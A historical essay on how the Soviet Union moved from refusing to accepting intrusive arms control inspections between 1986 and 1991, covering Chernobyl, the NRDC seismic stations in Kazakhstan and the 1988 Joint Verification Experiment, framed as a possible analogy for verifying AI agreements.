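# How the Soviet Union Came to Accept Intrusive Arms Control Inspections, 1986–1991, and Whether the Same Could Happen for AI

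## What inspection meant and why Moscow had refused it

Verification means finding out whether the parties to an arms control agreement are keeping it. A state can do some of this from outside, with satellites and radars, but the rest requires sending people to look. For about forty years after the Second World War, the Soviet Union rejected almost every proposal to send people, arguing that foreign inspectors would be spies. Between 1986 and 1991 it reversed itself and let foreign officers inspect its military exercises and count the missiles at its bases. American technicians lived beside one of its missile factories, and American instruments measured a nuclear explosion at one of its test sites. Any agreement between rival states to restrain artificial intelligence would probably meet the same obstacle, because each state would have to let others inspect places it prefers to keep closed.

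### Checking from a distance

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced the main agreements on long-range nuclear weapons before 1986, SALT I in 1972 and SALT II in 1979, though the United States never ratified the second. To check compliance with both, the two governments relied only on national technical means, which were each state's own satellites, radars and other sensors working from outside the other's territory. Each side agreed not to interfere with the other's sensors or deliberately hide things from them. SALT II also required visible differences between weapons that otherwise looked alike, so that a satellite could tell a bomber with cruise missiles from a bomber with ordinary bombs. Mikhail Kokeyev and Andrei Androsov, two Soviet Foreign Ministry officials, describe this requirement in *Verification* (1990), a history of their country's policy written for a United Nations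 research institute.

This method appeals to a secretive state because the other side can gather evidence without being let into any facility. It also works well on large objects that take a long time to build. Kokeyev and Androsov were confident that satellites would expose the secret construction of even a single missile silo or missile submarine.

Satellite monitoring works much less well on things that are small, mobile or indoors, and this largely determined what diplomats could limit. The SALT agreements limited launchers and left most warheads uncounted because nobody could count warheads from orbit. *The Verification Issue* (Dewey, 1987) describes the gaps in American knowledge in the last summer before the INF Treaty, the US–Soviet agreement to eliminate ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. American analysts did not know whether the largest Soviet missile, the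 SS-18, carried ten warheads or fourteen or more. For the mobile SS-20, they counted canisters and the sliding-roof garages that housed them, and their guesses at the number of spare missiles ranged from one to five per launcher. US intelligence failed to notice a big radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia for about eighteen months because it had no reason to look there.

Dewey wrote for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, and wanted the strictest possible terms, so his estimates of Soviet cheating deserve some caution. The technical point doesn't depend on those estimates. Kokeyev and Androsov concede a version of it when they write that even perfect sensors cannot rule out disputes over compliance and that many states have no satellites.

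### What a visit adds

An on-site inspection is a visit by foreign or international inspectors to a place on a state's territory to check compliance with an agreement. Inspectors can compare a declared inventory with what is in the building, watch a missile being cut up, and examine in person something that puzzled the people reading satellite photographs. They can't easily find a plant that nobody has told them about. Dewey thought this was the main weakness of any inspection scheme in a country as large as the Soviet Union, where a missile workshop could pass for an ordinary factory.

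So a good deal depends on who chooses the place, and on whether the host can say no. Four arrangements recur in the negotiations of the late 1980s:

- A quota inspection is a short-notice visit to a declared site, drawn from a fixed annual number. The host knows the list of possible sites but not which one comes next.
- In a challenge inspection the visiting side names a place, at short notice, because it suspects a violation there.
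- Anywhere-anytime inspection is the most demanding version: a right to inspect any place at any time, with no list of agreed sites and no right of refusal.
- Portal monitoring is a permanent watch at a factory. Inspectors live nearby and check what leaves the gates, largely without going inside.

An inspection is intrusive when it shows outsiders what the host would otherwise keep secret and the host cannot easily refuse it. A guided tour of a secret site is not intrusive if it reveals no secrets or if the host could easily have refused it.

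### The case for refusal

Moscow had not always opposed inspection. In March 1928, at the League of Nations disarmament talks, Soviet diplomats proposed on-site inspection wherever there was well-founded suspicion of a violation, and permanent supervision inside arms factories. Most Western states rejected the draft the following year. Kokeyev and Androsov cite the American policy that the United States would not tolerate inspection by foreign bodies. It is hard to know how much Soviet diplomats risked by making an offer so unlikely to be accepted, but the two countries' political systems clearly did not dictate the positions they took in the 1950s.

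The atomic bomb reversed the Soviet position on inspection. In 1946 the United States proposed international control over nuclear research (the Baruch Plan) while its own bombs remained in place. The Soviet government wanted a ban on the weapons or, failing that, time to catch up, and it saw the plan as a way to freeze the American lead.

This led to an argument about the order of inspection and disarmament, which Kokeyev and Androsov set out. Inspectors learn where a country keeps its weapons. That knowledge can be used to check disarmament, but if no disarmament has begun, it is simply intelligence. How much harm it does then depends on the balance of forces. In the 1950s the United States had many times more atomic weapons than the Soviet Union but lacked a good list of targets. A weaker side that reveals its sites helps the stronger side aim, and might even make a disarming first strike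 possible. Inspection therefore had to grow in step with disarmament, and full inspection could come only at the end.

The Americans replied that no one could safely disarm first and check afterwards. If the other side had declared too few weapons, a cut by half on paper might leave it with far more than half of what it had declared. Western governments therefore wanted a control body in place, and able to do its job, before they gave anything up. Each side preferred the order that put the early risk on the other. Kokeyev and Androsov accuse Western negotiators of sometimes demanding inspection because they expected a refusal, but grant that in some cases the wish for verifiable agreements was genuine.

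The two diplomats do not mention that secrecy was an asset the Soviet Union had and the United States mostly did not. Dewey observed that Moscow could learn much of what it needed from American newspapers and congressional hearings. Equal numbers of inspections would therefore have taught Moscow less than Washington, because Moscow already knew more of what its inspectors would go to see. This helps explain why offers of strict reciprocity did so little to persuade it. It also means that refusing inspections hid violations as well as weaknesses, and outsiders could not tell which it was hiding.

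### Open Skies and the 1959 plan

At the Geneva summit on 21 July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange blueprints of their military installations and accept unlimited aerial reconnaissance of each other's territory, according to the study *Open Skies*. The State Department writes that the flights were to cover nuclear facilities and launchpads. Soviet leaders refused. Officially, they objected that the flights would help the United States aim its weapons, according to Kokeyev and Androsov. Time recalled two years later that Pravda, the party newspaper, had called the idea "spying".

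The charge of spying had some basis. According to *Open Skies*, one purpose of the offer was to reduce the secrecy around Soviet military activity, and within a year of the refusal American U-2 aircraft were photographing Soviet territory without permission.

Nikita Khrushchev, then the Soviet leader, seems to have had a simpler worry than targeting. In *The Day We Shot Down the U-2*, his son, Sergei Khrushchev (2026), recalled him bringing home the American brochure for the plan, admiring the photographs, and concluding that such cameras must never fly over the country. "The Soviets' secret was that they had nothing to hide", the son wrote, explaining that his father feared the West might strike if it learned how weak the Soviet Union was. This is a son's recollection, and a little flattering to his father, but it fits the official argument well because both rest on Soviet inferiority. Both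 reasons should have weakened as the Soviet arsenal grew, and Kokeyev and Androsov accept that the refusal was out of date by the 1970s, when the Soviet Union had reached parity.

Accusations that Moscow feared any control at all did some damage, and in September 1959 Khrushchev responded at the United Nations by proposing general and complete disarmament within four years. The extent of verification would match the disarmament completed at each stage. Once disarmament was complete, an international body would have free access to every relevant site and the right to photograph the country from the air. Two years later, Soviet and American negotiators signed a joint declaration of principles under which inspectors would have "unrestricted access without veto to all places" necessary for verification. By 1961, the Soviet Union had accepted something close to anywhere-anytime inspection on paper,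 but only as part of general and complete disarmament, which no one expected to happen.

In the memoir that appeared as Time's *Breaking with Moscow*, Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, described the plan as a propaganda success that Western leaders recognised as a ploy but did not want to oppose publicly. The reasoning behind it may still have been sincere. A government can believe that inspection before disarmament is dangerous and also see propaganda value in proposing a disarmament so complete that the question never arises. In practice, the plan offered unlimited inspection only in the distant future, with almost none before then.

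### Small exceptions

Despite their usual refusal, Soviet negotiators several times offered to accept some inspections as part of a ban on nuclear testing. In July 1960 they offered three a year on the territory of each nuclear power, to examine tremors that might be hidden explosions. The United States and Britain wanted twenty. By early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering two or three inspections a year plus three automatic seismic stations, and the Western demand had fallen to seven inspections and seven stations. The two sides never agreed on the numbers. The treaty signed in Moscow that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where the parties thought inspectors unnecessary, but did not ban underground tests.

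Kokeyev and Androsov blame the West for this failure. Their account of the haggling is one-sided, but it shows that Moscow's refusal was never quite absolute. Inspectors would presumably have learned very little about missile bases from a handful of visits to earthquake zones, each triggered by instrument readings.

A more formal exception followed in 1976, in a treaty on nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes such as large engineering works. The treaty set a limit of 150 kilotons on any single explosion, but it allowed groups of charges, fired close together, with a combined yield of up to 1,500 kilotons. From a distance, seismologists could not reliably separate the charges in such a group. The solution, as the State Department's *Telegram 95986 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva* explained to American allies, was a sliding scale:

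| Planned yield | Rights of the other side's observers |
|---|---|
| Below 100 kilotons | None; remote sensors and data from the host |
| 100 to 150 kilotons | Presence only if both sides agree it is needed |
| Group above 150 kilotons | Measurement of each explosion from the speed of its shock wave |
| Group of 500 to 1,500 kilotons | The same, plus a local network of seismometers to catch an undeclared extra charge |

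American officials called this a breakthrough and the first Soviet agreement to on-site observation on Soviet territory. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, President Ford made the same point at the signing on 28 May 1976 and promised Soviet observers equal access in the United States.

The concession was narrow, because it covered only explosions away from the weapons test sites, and a host that kept its projects below 100 kilotons never had to receive observers. The treaty also brought no observers in the following decade, because it entered into force only on 11 December 1990, according to the State Department's history in *Treaty Between The United States of America and The Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1976). In talks on a complete test ban between 1977 and 1980, the Soviet side went further and accepted inspections on request, but the host could decline if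 it gave reasons, so these inspections were not intrusive by the definition above.

### The statement of 15 January 1986

Three men matter most in what came next. Mikhail Gorbachev became General Secretary of the Communist Party, and so leader of the country, in March 1985. In his foreign policy doctrine, the "new thinking", he argued that security in the nuclear age is mutual and that states must reach it by political means. Eduard Shevardnadze, a party leader from Georgia with no background in diplomacy, became his foreign minister that July. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev had headed the General Staff, the military's central planning body, since 1984, and his officers drafted the disarmament programme that Gorbachev announced on 15 January 1986.

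Gorbachev's 1986 programme aimed to abolish all nuclear weapons in three stages by the end of 1999. *USSR Advances Major Peace Plan* (Gorbachev, 1986), the English text for readers abroad, contained a short clause on verification. It provided for both national technical means and on-site inspections to verify the destruction and limitation of weapons, and stated that the Soviet Union was ready to agree on "any other additional verification measures".

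The Russian original, Gorbachev's *Заявление Генерального секретаря ЦК КПСС М.С. Горбачева* (1986), contains more specific offers later in the text. If the United States joined the Soviet moratorium on nuclear tests, Gorbachev would accept international monitoring, with on-site inspection where necessary. Verification, he said, was "not a problem" for his side. A ban on weapons in space could include opening the relevant laboratories to inspectors. He would declare the locations of chemical weapons plants and allow international checks as the stocks and factories were eliminated. For troop cuts in central Europe, he suggested permanent control posts to watch forces entering the zone. On the Stockholm talks about military exercises, which produced the first binding agreement on inspections eight months later, he spoke only of giving notice of exercises and offered no inspections.

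Khrushchev had offered full inspection once disarmament was complete. Gorbachev made an important change by offering inspection along with partial steps, including a test moratorium that would not remove any weapons. This broke with the old rule that inspection without disarmament is espionage.

The promise was also easy to make, because Gorbachev named no number of visits and no period of notice, and left open whether a host could refuse. The clause was part of a plan to abolish nuclear weapons by a fixed date, which looked enough like the Soviet disarmament proposal of 1959 for sceptics in Washington to treat it as more of the same. Kokeyev and Androsov claim that with this clause the problem of verification "no longer existed", at least in broad political terms. They are more believable in their introduction, where they write that a full change of policy took the Soviet Union time and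 considerable effort.

The main events of the next six years were these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 April 1986 | A reactor explodes at Chernobyl; in September the Soviet Union signs two international conventions on nuclear accidents |
| July 1986 | American scientists set up seismic instruments near the Semipalatinsk nuclear test site |
| September 1986 | Thirty-five states agree in Stockholm on inspections of military exercises |
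| August 1987 | American officers inspect a Soviet exercise near Minsk |
| September 1987 | Members of the US Congress visit the Krasnoyarsk radar |
| October 1987 | Soviet officers display chemical munitions to foreign visitors at Shikhany |
| 8 December 1987 | Gorbachev and Reagan sign the INF Treaty |
| July 1988 | INF inspections begin, including portal monitoring at the Votkinsk missile factory |
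| August and September 1988 | Each side measures a nuclear explosion at the other's test site |
| October 1989 | Shevardnadze admits that the Krasnoyarsk radar violated the ABM Treaty, the 1972 agreement limiting missile defences |
| December 1990 | The test treaties of 1974 and 1976 enter into force with new inspection protocols |
| January 1991 | American and British experts visit Soviet biological laboratories, where their hosts conceal a weapons programme |
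| July 1991 | Gorbachev and President Bush sign START, the treaty reducing long-range nuclear arms |
| December 1991 | The Soviet Union dissolves |

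## Chernobyl and the rules on reporting nuclear accidents

On 26 April 1986, three months after Gorbachev accepted on-site inspection in principle in his January statement, a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government announced nothing for almost three days, and by then Swedish instruments had detected the fallout. Within five months the accident led to two international conventions. The shock of the accident is also said to have turned Soviet leaders towards arms inspections. That claim can be tested against the records of the Politburo, the small committee at the top of the Communist Party.

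### From the explosion to the first announcement

News of the explosion reached Moscow in less than three hours, according to a Soviet safety official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Experiments at Chernobyl*. But officials gave the country's leaders much false information before those leaders misled anyone else. The energy ministry's first account claimed that the fire was out by 3:30 a.m. and that staff were taking steps to cool the reactor. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, published that account as *Urgent Report* (1986). The archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019) explains that health ministry representatives saw no need to evacuate the town and that the station's director reported that the reactor was undamaged.

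Better information reached Moscow on Sunday 27 April, and the government ordered the evacuation of Pripyat, the town beside the plant. Buses began to leave about 36 hours after the explosion. The civil defence organisation had pressed for the population to be informed promptly, according to *Political Fallout* (2017), a study of the emergency response. Meanwhile, the wind had carried radioactive dust over Lithuania and on to Sweden.

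Shortly before 7 a.m. on 28 April, staff at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden found high radioactivity around the site, as a Swedish meteorologist recalled in the Kyiv Post. Forsmark sent about 600 workers away because the Swedes thought the plant might be leaking, according to RFE/RL. After ruling that out, Sweden asked Moscow for an explanation.

The Politburo met the same day, and the National Security Archive's *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo* (1986) gives an almost verbatim record. Vladimir Dolgikh, the party secretary for heavy industry, reported 130 people with radiation poisoning and said that all but 5,000 of the town's 45,000 residents had left. Viktor Chebrikov, the head of the KGB, said that the population was calm but that only a small circle of people knew about the accident. Gorbachev wanted a statement quickly. Anatoly Dobrynin, who had been ambassador in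 Washington for more than two decades, pointed out that the Americans would notice the explosion and the cloud anyway. Andrei Gromyko, the former foreign minister, asked for wording that would not cause panic.

Nobody in this record mentions Sweden, so we can't tell from it whether Swedish questions forced the announcement. Ukrinform's *Chornobyl* attributes the announcement to international pressure, which is plausible given the timing. Dobrynin's remark points to a more general problem for Soviet secrecy. The government couldn't hide a reactor fire by keeping visitors out, as it could with a factory, because the radioactive material crossed its borders.

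That evening the television news broadcast a 14-second statement. The text carried by UPI (1986) acknowledged damage to a reactor and mentioned measures to deal with the consequences. The White House had apparently received no notice through diplomatic channels. The CIA learned of the accident first from Sweden and then from the Soviet announcement, according to a declassified memorandum cited in *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020).

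### What the public heard in May

On 29 April the Politburo set up a group under the prime minister, Nikolai Ryzhkov, to manage the disaster. At its first meeting, according to a protocol published by the National Security Archive, the group approved separate texts for the press, the leaders of some capitalist countries and the leaders of some socialist ones. Soviet officials first met reporters on 6 May. They blamed local experts for misjudging the accident and insisted that the notice issued on the evening of 28 April had been "timely", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Cite Local Officials’ Misjudgment* (1986).

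They left out the hospital figures that the Politburo group was recording in secret on the same days. On 6 May the group counted 3,454 people in hospital, 367 of them with radiation sickness. By 12 May there were 10,198 in hospital, 345 of them with symptoms of radiation sickness. Alla Yaroshinskaya, the journalist who published these protocols, notes in an essay for the National Security Archive that the health ministry had just raised the permitted radiation dose tenfold. She believes this explains why hospitals soon began to discharge people in large numbers.

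Gorbachev first spoke publicly about the accident on 14 May, on television. He said nine people had died and 299 were in hospital. The hospital figure was close to the secret count of radiation sickness cases, but he did not mention the thousands of people under observation. He claimed that the government had released details as fast as it learned them, and he called Western reporting "a mountain of lies", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Says the ‘Worst Is Over,’ Blasts West ‘Lies’*. The British embassy found "no real hint of apology" in the speech, according to a telegram summarised in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Chernobyl* (2017).

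In the speech, Gorbachev also extended the Soviet moratorium on nuclear tests to 6 August, the anniversary of Hiroshima, and called for an international early warning system for nuclear accidents. The idea for the warning system was not entirely his own, since Western leaders at a summit in Tokyo had asked for better sharing of information earlier that month. A draft American statement in the Reagan Library (1986) noted how closely his proposals resembled theirs.

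### What Soviet experts disclosed in Vienna

The Politburo received the results of its own inquiry on 3 July. Boris Shcherbina, who led the investigation, blamed the operators first, but he also described serious faults in the reactor's design. In this type of reactor, steam forming in the cooling water sped up the nuclear reaction, and the effect was twice as strong as the designers had calculated. The control rods, which should have stopped the reaction, could strengthen it when first inserted. His experts warned that an international inspection would leave the reactor "ostracized", according to the National Security Archive's *CC CPSU Politburo Session July 3 1986* (1986).

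Soviet leaders had to decide how much to tell foreigners about the accident. *Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session About Chernobyl* (1986), written by Gorbachev's foreign policy assistant Anatoly Chernyaev, records the argument. The energy minister observed that foreign specialists had already modelled the accident, and asked whether the government should now "present lies to the IAEA" (the International Atomic Energy Agency). Gorbachev answered that openness would be a victory and secrets would do harm. "Whatever is not a specifically military issue should not be kept secret", he said, though he also told his colleagues not to hurry to publish anything about the meeting itself.

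The public version, issued on 19 July, focused on the badly prepared and poorly supervised experiment under way that night (Los Angeles Times, 1986). In the last week of August, a delegation led by the chemist Valery Legasov presented a much longer account at an IAEA meeting of experts. The delegation described the sequence of events and the operators' violations in more detail than Western specialists had expected, and acknowledged that steam could speed up the reaction. But it left out the dangerous behaviour of the control rods, which Shcherbina had explained to the Politburo seven weeks before. In 1992 the agency's safety advisers revised their first report on the accident and gave the reactor's design a larger share of the blame.

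The omission concerned a civilian power station, so it is hard to justify even by Gorbachev's own rule. A full account would have cast doubt on the other Soviet reactors of the same type, which the country could not easily do without. The experts in Vienna could question the delegation but had no right to examine the reactors or the design records. The Soviet government had become far more forthcoming, but it still chose what outsiders would learn.

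### The two conventions

Meanwhile, diplomats had turned the May proposals into two conventions, which experts from 56 countries wrote in four weeks, between 21 July and 15 August. More than 50 states signed on 26 September, and the Soviet Union declared that it would apply both immediately, without waiting for ratification, according to Kokeyev and Androsov. This would have been remarkably fast for an arms treaty, but the obligations were much lighter, which presumably helped.

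The first convention, available as the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), requires states to give notice of an accident that releases or is likely to release radioactive material, if the release has crossed or may cross a border and could affect another state's radiological safety. It covers only accidents involving listed activities, including reactors, fuel plants, waste sites, the transport of nuclear fuel and satellite power supplies. The convention sets no radiation threshold for this duty, so in practice the state where the accident happens is the first to judge whether it must give notice.

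That state must "forthwith" tell the countries at risk and the IAEA what has happened, when and where. It must then promptly pass on whatever it has about:

- the facility and the known or suspected cause;
- the quantity, composition and height of the release, and how it will probably behave;
- the weather, and the results of radiation monitoring;
- the measures taken to protect people outside the site.

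If the convention had existed in April, Moscow could perhaps have claimed not to know enough to report on the Saturday. By Sunday, when it was evacuating a town and tracking a radioactive cloud over Vilnius, it would have had to notify its neighbours, who would have learned of the accident about a day earlier than they did.

Military accidents were harder to agree on. Delegates from India, Mexico and Spain argued that people downwind do not care whether radiation comes from a civilian plant or a military one. The Soviet delegation then offered to report every nuclear accident with effects across borders, including accidents on warships and submarines, accidents involving nuclear weapons, and accidents during nuclear tests. The list in the final text is narrower. It covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located", which on a plain reading includes a reactor on a submarine, but it leaves out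 weapons and tests. States "may" report accidents that are outside the list or below the threshold, but they are not required to.

Kokeyev and Androsov write of an "obligation" to report military accidents, which overstates what the convention requires for weapons. They are right that the Soviet offer went further than the convention, and that Moscow acted on it in October 1986 by voluntarily reporting an accident on one of its nuclear submarines. The offer came within weeks of Gorbachev's instruction that military matters could stay secret. It was a smaller concession than it may seem, because a country contaminated by another's accident will probably detect it.

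Neither convention gives anyone the right to inspect a site, even to check what a state has reported. Under the first, an affected state can ask for more information or consultations, and the notifying state must answer promptly "as far as is reasonably practicable". A dispute can go to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice, but a state can opt out of both when it joins.

The second convention can bring foreigners to the scene of an accident, but only by invitation. Under the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), a state in trouble "may" ask for help but does not have to, and other states decide whether to give it. The requesting state directs the work on its own territory unless the parties agree otherwise. The visitors are there to treat patients or measure radiation. They must protect any confidential information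 they come across, and either side can call for the assistance to end.

### Did the accident change Soviet policy on inspections?

An essay on Gorbachev in Boston Review argues that he wavered between the old nuclear doctrine and his own wish to abolish nuclear weapons until the Chernobyl explosion "forced his hand". Immediately afterwards he decided to seek a breakthrough in arms control, and the first result was the Stockholm agreement on inspecting military exercises. Shevardnadze later said that the accident "tore the blindfold from our eyes".

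Records from the time support parts of this. In *CC CPSU Politburo Session, June 5, 1986*, Chernyaev (1986) reports Gorbachev telling the Politburo that one or two more such accidents would be worse than total nuclear war. Gorbachev wanted allied governments to hear the truth, "not what our newspapers have written so far". At the July meeting, the defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, compared Chernobyl to a weapon of mass destruction and admitted that nuclear warhead storage was in poor order. Dolgikh complained about the extreme secrecy of the ministry that built both reactors and bombs.

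Ryzhkov came closest to the subject of inspection. He wanted the Soviet nuclear safety agency to have an absolute right of access, because its staff were "not allowed anywhere", as Chernyaev noted. Having just lost a reactor as a result, the government might plausibly have reconsidered its restrictions on access more generally. But admitting American officers would have been a much bigger step than admitting Soviet safety inspectors, and nobody at these meetings proposed it. Gorbachev's exception for military matters covered most of what arms inspectors would want to see.

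Later testimony adds little. Twenty years on, Gorbachev called Chernobyl a "historic turning point", in a passage quoted in Savranskaya's volume, but he was writing about freedom of expression and the survival of the Soviet system. Akhromeyev ran the military side of the clean-up. His report on it, as the same volume summarises it, covers personnel and equipment (22,500 servicemen and 18,818 flights) and gives no sign of any conclusions he may have drawn about secrecy.

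A more serious problem for the catalyst theory is that Gorbachev's position began to change before the explosion in April. He had accepted on-site inspection in principle in January, in a programme that Akhromeyev's own officers drafted. Even the Boston Review essay traces his new view of security to the months after his first summit with Reagan, in November 1985, and says he had an economic reason to want to end the arms race that was unrelated to Chernobyl.

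Chernobyl may have hastened what followed. The accident happened between January, when Moscow made a vague promise, and August, when it first made that promise specific by accepting inspections of troops. Chernobyl had embarrassed the institutions with the most to hide, and it gave Gorbachev a reason to show foreign governments that they could trust him. Both effects would have weakened the opponents of inspection. The timing fits this account, but Moscow could also have been moving toward inspections already and would then have accepted them by August without the accident. To decide between these explanations, we would need evidence that someone in Moscow used Chernobyl to win an argument about foreign inspectors, and Chernyaev's notes from June and July record no such argument. Anyone who expects a serious AI incident to lead to inspections faces the same uncertainty.

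## American scientists at Soviet nuclear test sites

On 9 July 1986, six days after the Politburo argued over what to tell the world about Chernobyl, American seismologists set up instruments at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan, about 200 kilometres from the main Soviet nuclear test site at Semipalatinsk. They came on behalf of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group that opposed nuclear testing, not on behalf of the US government.

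### Three stations in Kazakhstan

Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the NRDC, proposed the project, and Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, won Soviet approval for it. Reagan had cited doubts about verification when he declined to join the Soviet test moratorium that began in August 1985. Cochran thought scientists could answer those doubts, without waiting for a treaty, by putting seismometers near both countries' test sites and showing that they worked. He presented the idea at a workshop in Moscow on 22 May 1986. The NRDC and the Academy signed an agreement six days later, according to Cochran's *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (1987).

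By then Velikhov had government approval for the basic idea. The party's Central Committee formally approved it in a *CPSU CC Resolution* (1986) dated 9 July, the day the first station went up. The committee accepted a memo that six officials, including Shevardnadze and the defence minister, Sokolov, had submitted in June. The military had strongly opposed the project, as Hoffman (2010) recounts in *The Glasnost tours*, so Sokolov's name on the memo suggests that the military had given way by late June. In return it got a clause in the agreement requiring the Americans to switch off their monitors if Soviet testing resumed.

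By the end of August the team had three stations running. Two American seismologists at a time worked there with Soviet colleagues. Soviet crews later drilled boreholes 70 to 100 metres into the granite to keep more sensitive instruments away from surface noise. The stations could record earthquakes, mining blasts and American tests in Nevada.

The scientists wanted to learn how quiet the ground was and how well it carried high-frequency waves, because both determine how small an explosion a network can detect. Cochran cited a calculation that 40 such stations, 25 of them inside the Soviet Union, could verify a one-kiloton limit, even if someone muffled the bomb by exploding it in a large cavity. He reported that the first data were consistent with the calculation's assumptions. In September 1987 the two teams tested the stations by setting off three chemical charges of 9 to 20 tons. Khalturin,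 Rautian and Richards's *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions* (1998) lists magnitudes between 2.7 and 3.1 for these explosions. The biggest charge was 7,500 times smaller than the largest nuclear test the superpowers then allowed themselves.

The Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February 1987, and the clause took effect. A few days before each test, a military official flew to each station, where the teams shut down and sealed the instruments. The stations could restart the day after the test, but getting the Americans back to them was slow, and in the first weeks the stations were shut down about half the time. Cochran argued that this did little harm, since the project aimed to detect secret tests and the NRDC was now getting advance notice of Soviet tests that Moscow had never announced before. That is a fair defence of the research, but the arrangement was clearly flawed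 as a model for verification, because the host could have the instruments switched off whenever it wanted to test.

### The dispute over 150 kilotons

The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty prohibited underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons. The United States had not ratified it, but both governments said they were observing it. The Reagan administration claimed that the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit, which gave the administration a reason to distrust any further agreement on testing. The claim relied on estimating the size of Soviet explosions from seismic waves, and those estimates depended on the geology of the test site.

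Seismologists estimate the yield of a distant explosion from its magnitude, a measure of the seismic waves it sends through the Earth. They had calibrated the conversion from magnitude to yield mainly on American tests in Nevada, where they knew the yields. But the hot, geologically active rock deep under Nevada absorbs more of the waves than the older, more stable rock under Kazakhstan. A bomb exploded at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, therefore has a higher magnitude at distant stations than the same bomb exploded in Nevada.

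Khalturin and colleagues give one formula for each site, where m is the magnitude and Y the yield in kilotons:

- Semipalatinsk: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y
- Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y

Suppose that seismometers around the world record a Soviet test at magnitude 6.1. The yield then depends heavily on which formula the analyst uses, and on how much the analyst subtracts from the magnitude to allow for the difference in rock:

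| Method | Calculation of log₁₀ Y | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada formula, no correction | (6.10 − 3.92) ÷ 0.81 = 2.69 | about 490 kilotons |
| Nevada formula, 0.2 subtracted | (5.90 − 3.92) ÷ 0.81 = 2.44 | about 280 kilotons |
| Nevada formula, 0.45 subtracted | (5.65 − 3.92) ÷ 0.81 = 2.14 | about 135 kilotons |
| Semipalatinsk formula | (6.10 − 4.45) ÷ 0.75 = 2.20 | about 160 kilotons |

The argument in Washington was over the middle two rows. In 1977 the US government accepted a correction of 0.2, although its own researchers had evidence for at least 0.4. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, put the correct figure for Semipalatinsk at 0.45 and attributed the charge of Soviet cheating to the use of 0.2.

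They had several independent reasons. Yields estimated from surface waves, which the deep rock hardly affects, were a quarter to a third of the uncorrected estimates. The early Soviet tests also made little sense without a correction. Soviet designers would have run a great many tests around 100 kilotons but almost none between 10 and 14, the range in which Americans did much of their work on the small first stage that sets off a thermonuclear weapon. With a large correction, the two countries' early programmes look much alike. A former director of Livermore, one of the American weapons laboratories, wrote that its internal documents had reported no evidence of Soviet cheating.

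Even with the 0.45 correction, Evernden and Marsh calculated that the largest Soviet tests since 1978 averaged about 175 kilotons, still over the limit. They expected local geology to explain the excess and saw no military advantage in it. An error of 0.1 in the magnitude changes the estimated yield by about a third, so an analyst working from abroad could not tell a 175-kiloton test from a legal one with much confidence.

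The NRDC stations could help estimate the yields of Soviet tests even though they were off during those tests. A seismic wave loses as much strength travelling from Nevada to Kazakhstan as it does in the other direction. The stations could measure that loss directly by recording American tests, whose yields the US government knew, and analysts could then use it to correct Nevada readings of Soviet tests. Cochran said the preliminary results were consistent with Soviet compliance.

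### The official experiment of 1988

The administration made a better argument than the 0.2 correction when it said that distant seismometers were too inaccurate to verify the treaty, whatever correction was used. The journal article *Test ban compliance* describes this argument. The administration wanted to measure large Soviet tests on site with a device called CORRTEX. To use it, technicians lower a cable into a hole near the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast the cable shortens indicates the yield.

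Soviet experts replied that a visitor who did not know the exact layout of the hole and the properties of the rock could be wrong by a factor of two or more. The Soviet side also saw the proposal as an attempt by officials who opposed arms control to make the talks appear to be moving, and Cochran agreed. There was also a genuine disagreement about how much certainty a treaty needs. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, argued that nobody can call a treaty verifiable without first judging what risk is acceptable and how likely the other side is to cheat.

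The disagreement about method held up the American half of the NRDC project. Soviet seismologists were supposed to help set up three stations around the Nevada test site. For a while, American officials would not let them visit the locations, even though American scientists could live near the Soviet test site. The Los Angeles Times reported that officials refused because the seismologists did not represent the Soviet government. According to Cochran, they could have gone if they had first watched a nuclear explosion and a CORRTEX demonstration, but Moscow would not permit that. They had seven days in the country and, while in California, chose the sites from slides, maps and rock samples.

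The two governments began full negotiations on testing in November 1987 and decided to try both methods. In January 1988 each sent a delegation to the other's test site, and at the Moscow summit on 31 May their foreign ministers signed an agreement on a Joint Verification Experiment. Each side would explode a bomb of 100 to 150 kilotons while the other measured it. The American explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August and the Soviet one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Unlike the NRDC team, the American officials worked at the Soviet test site itself, with equipment close to the bomb.

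The Soviet test also let seismologists check their own estimates. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, combined body waves and surface waves and calculated 113 kilotons. Priestley, Walter and colleagues (1990), in *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion*, recorded the explosion at four stations within about 750 kilometres, the kind of recording the 1986 agreement had ruled out. They used a different type of wave and a formula calibrated in Nevada, and got 118 kilotons. Both results fell within the agreed range and differed by 5 kilotons, so the seismic method looked considerably better than its critics had claimed. But this was one well-prepared explosion with both sides cooperating, so it was weaker evidence of how the method would perform against a government trying to cheat.

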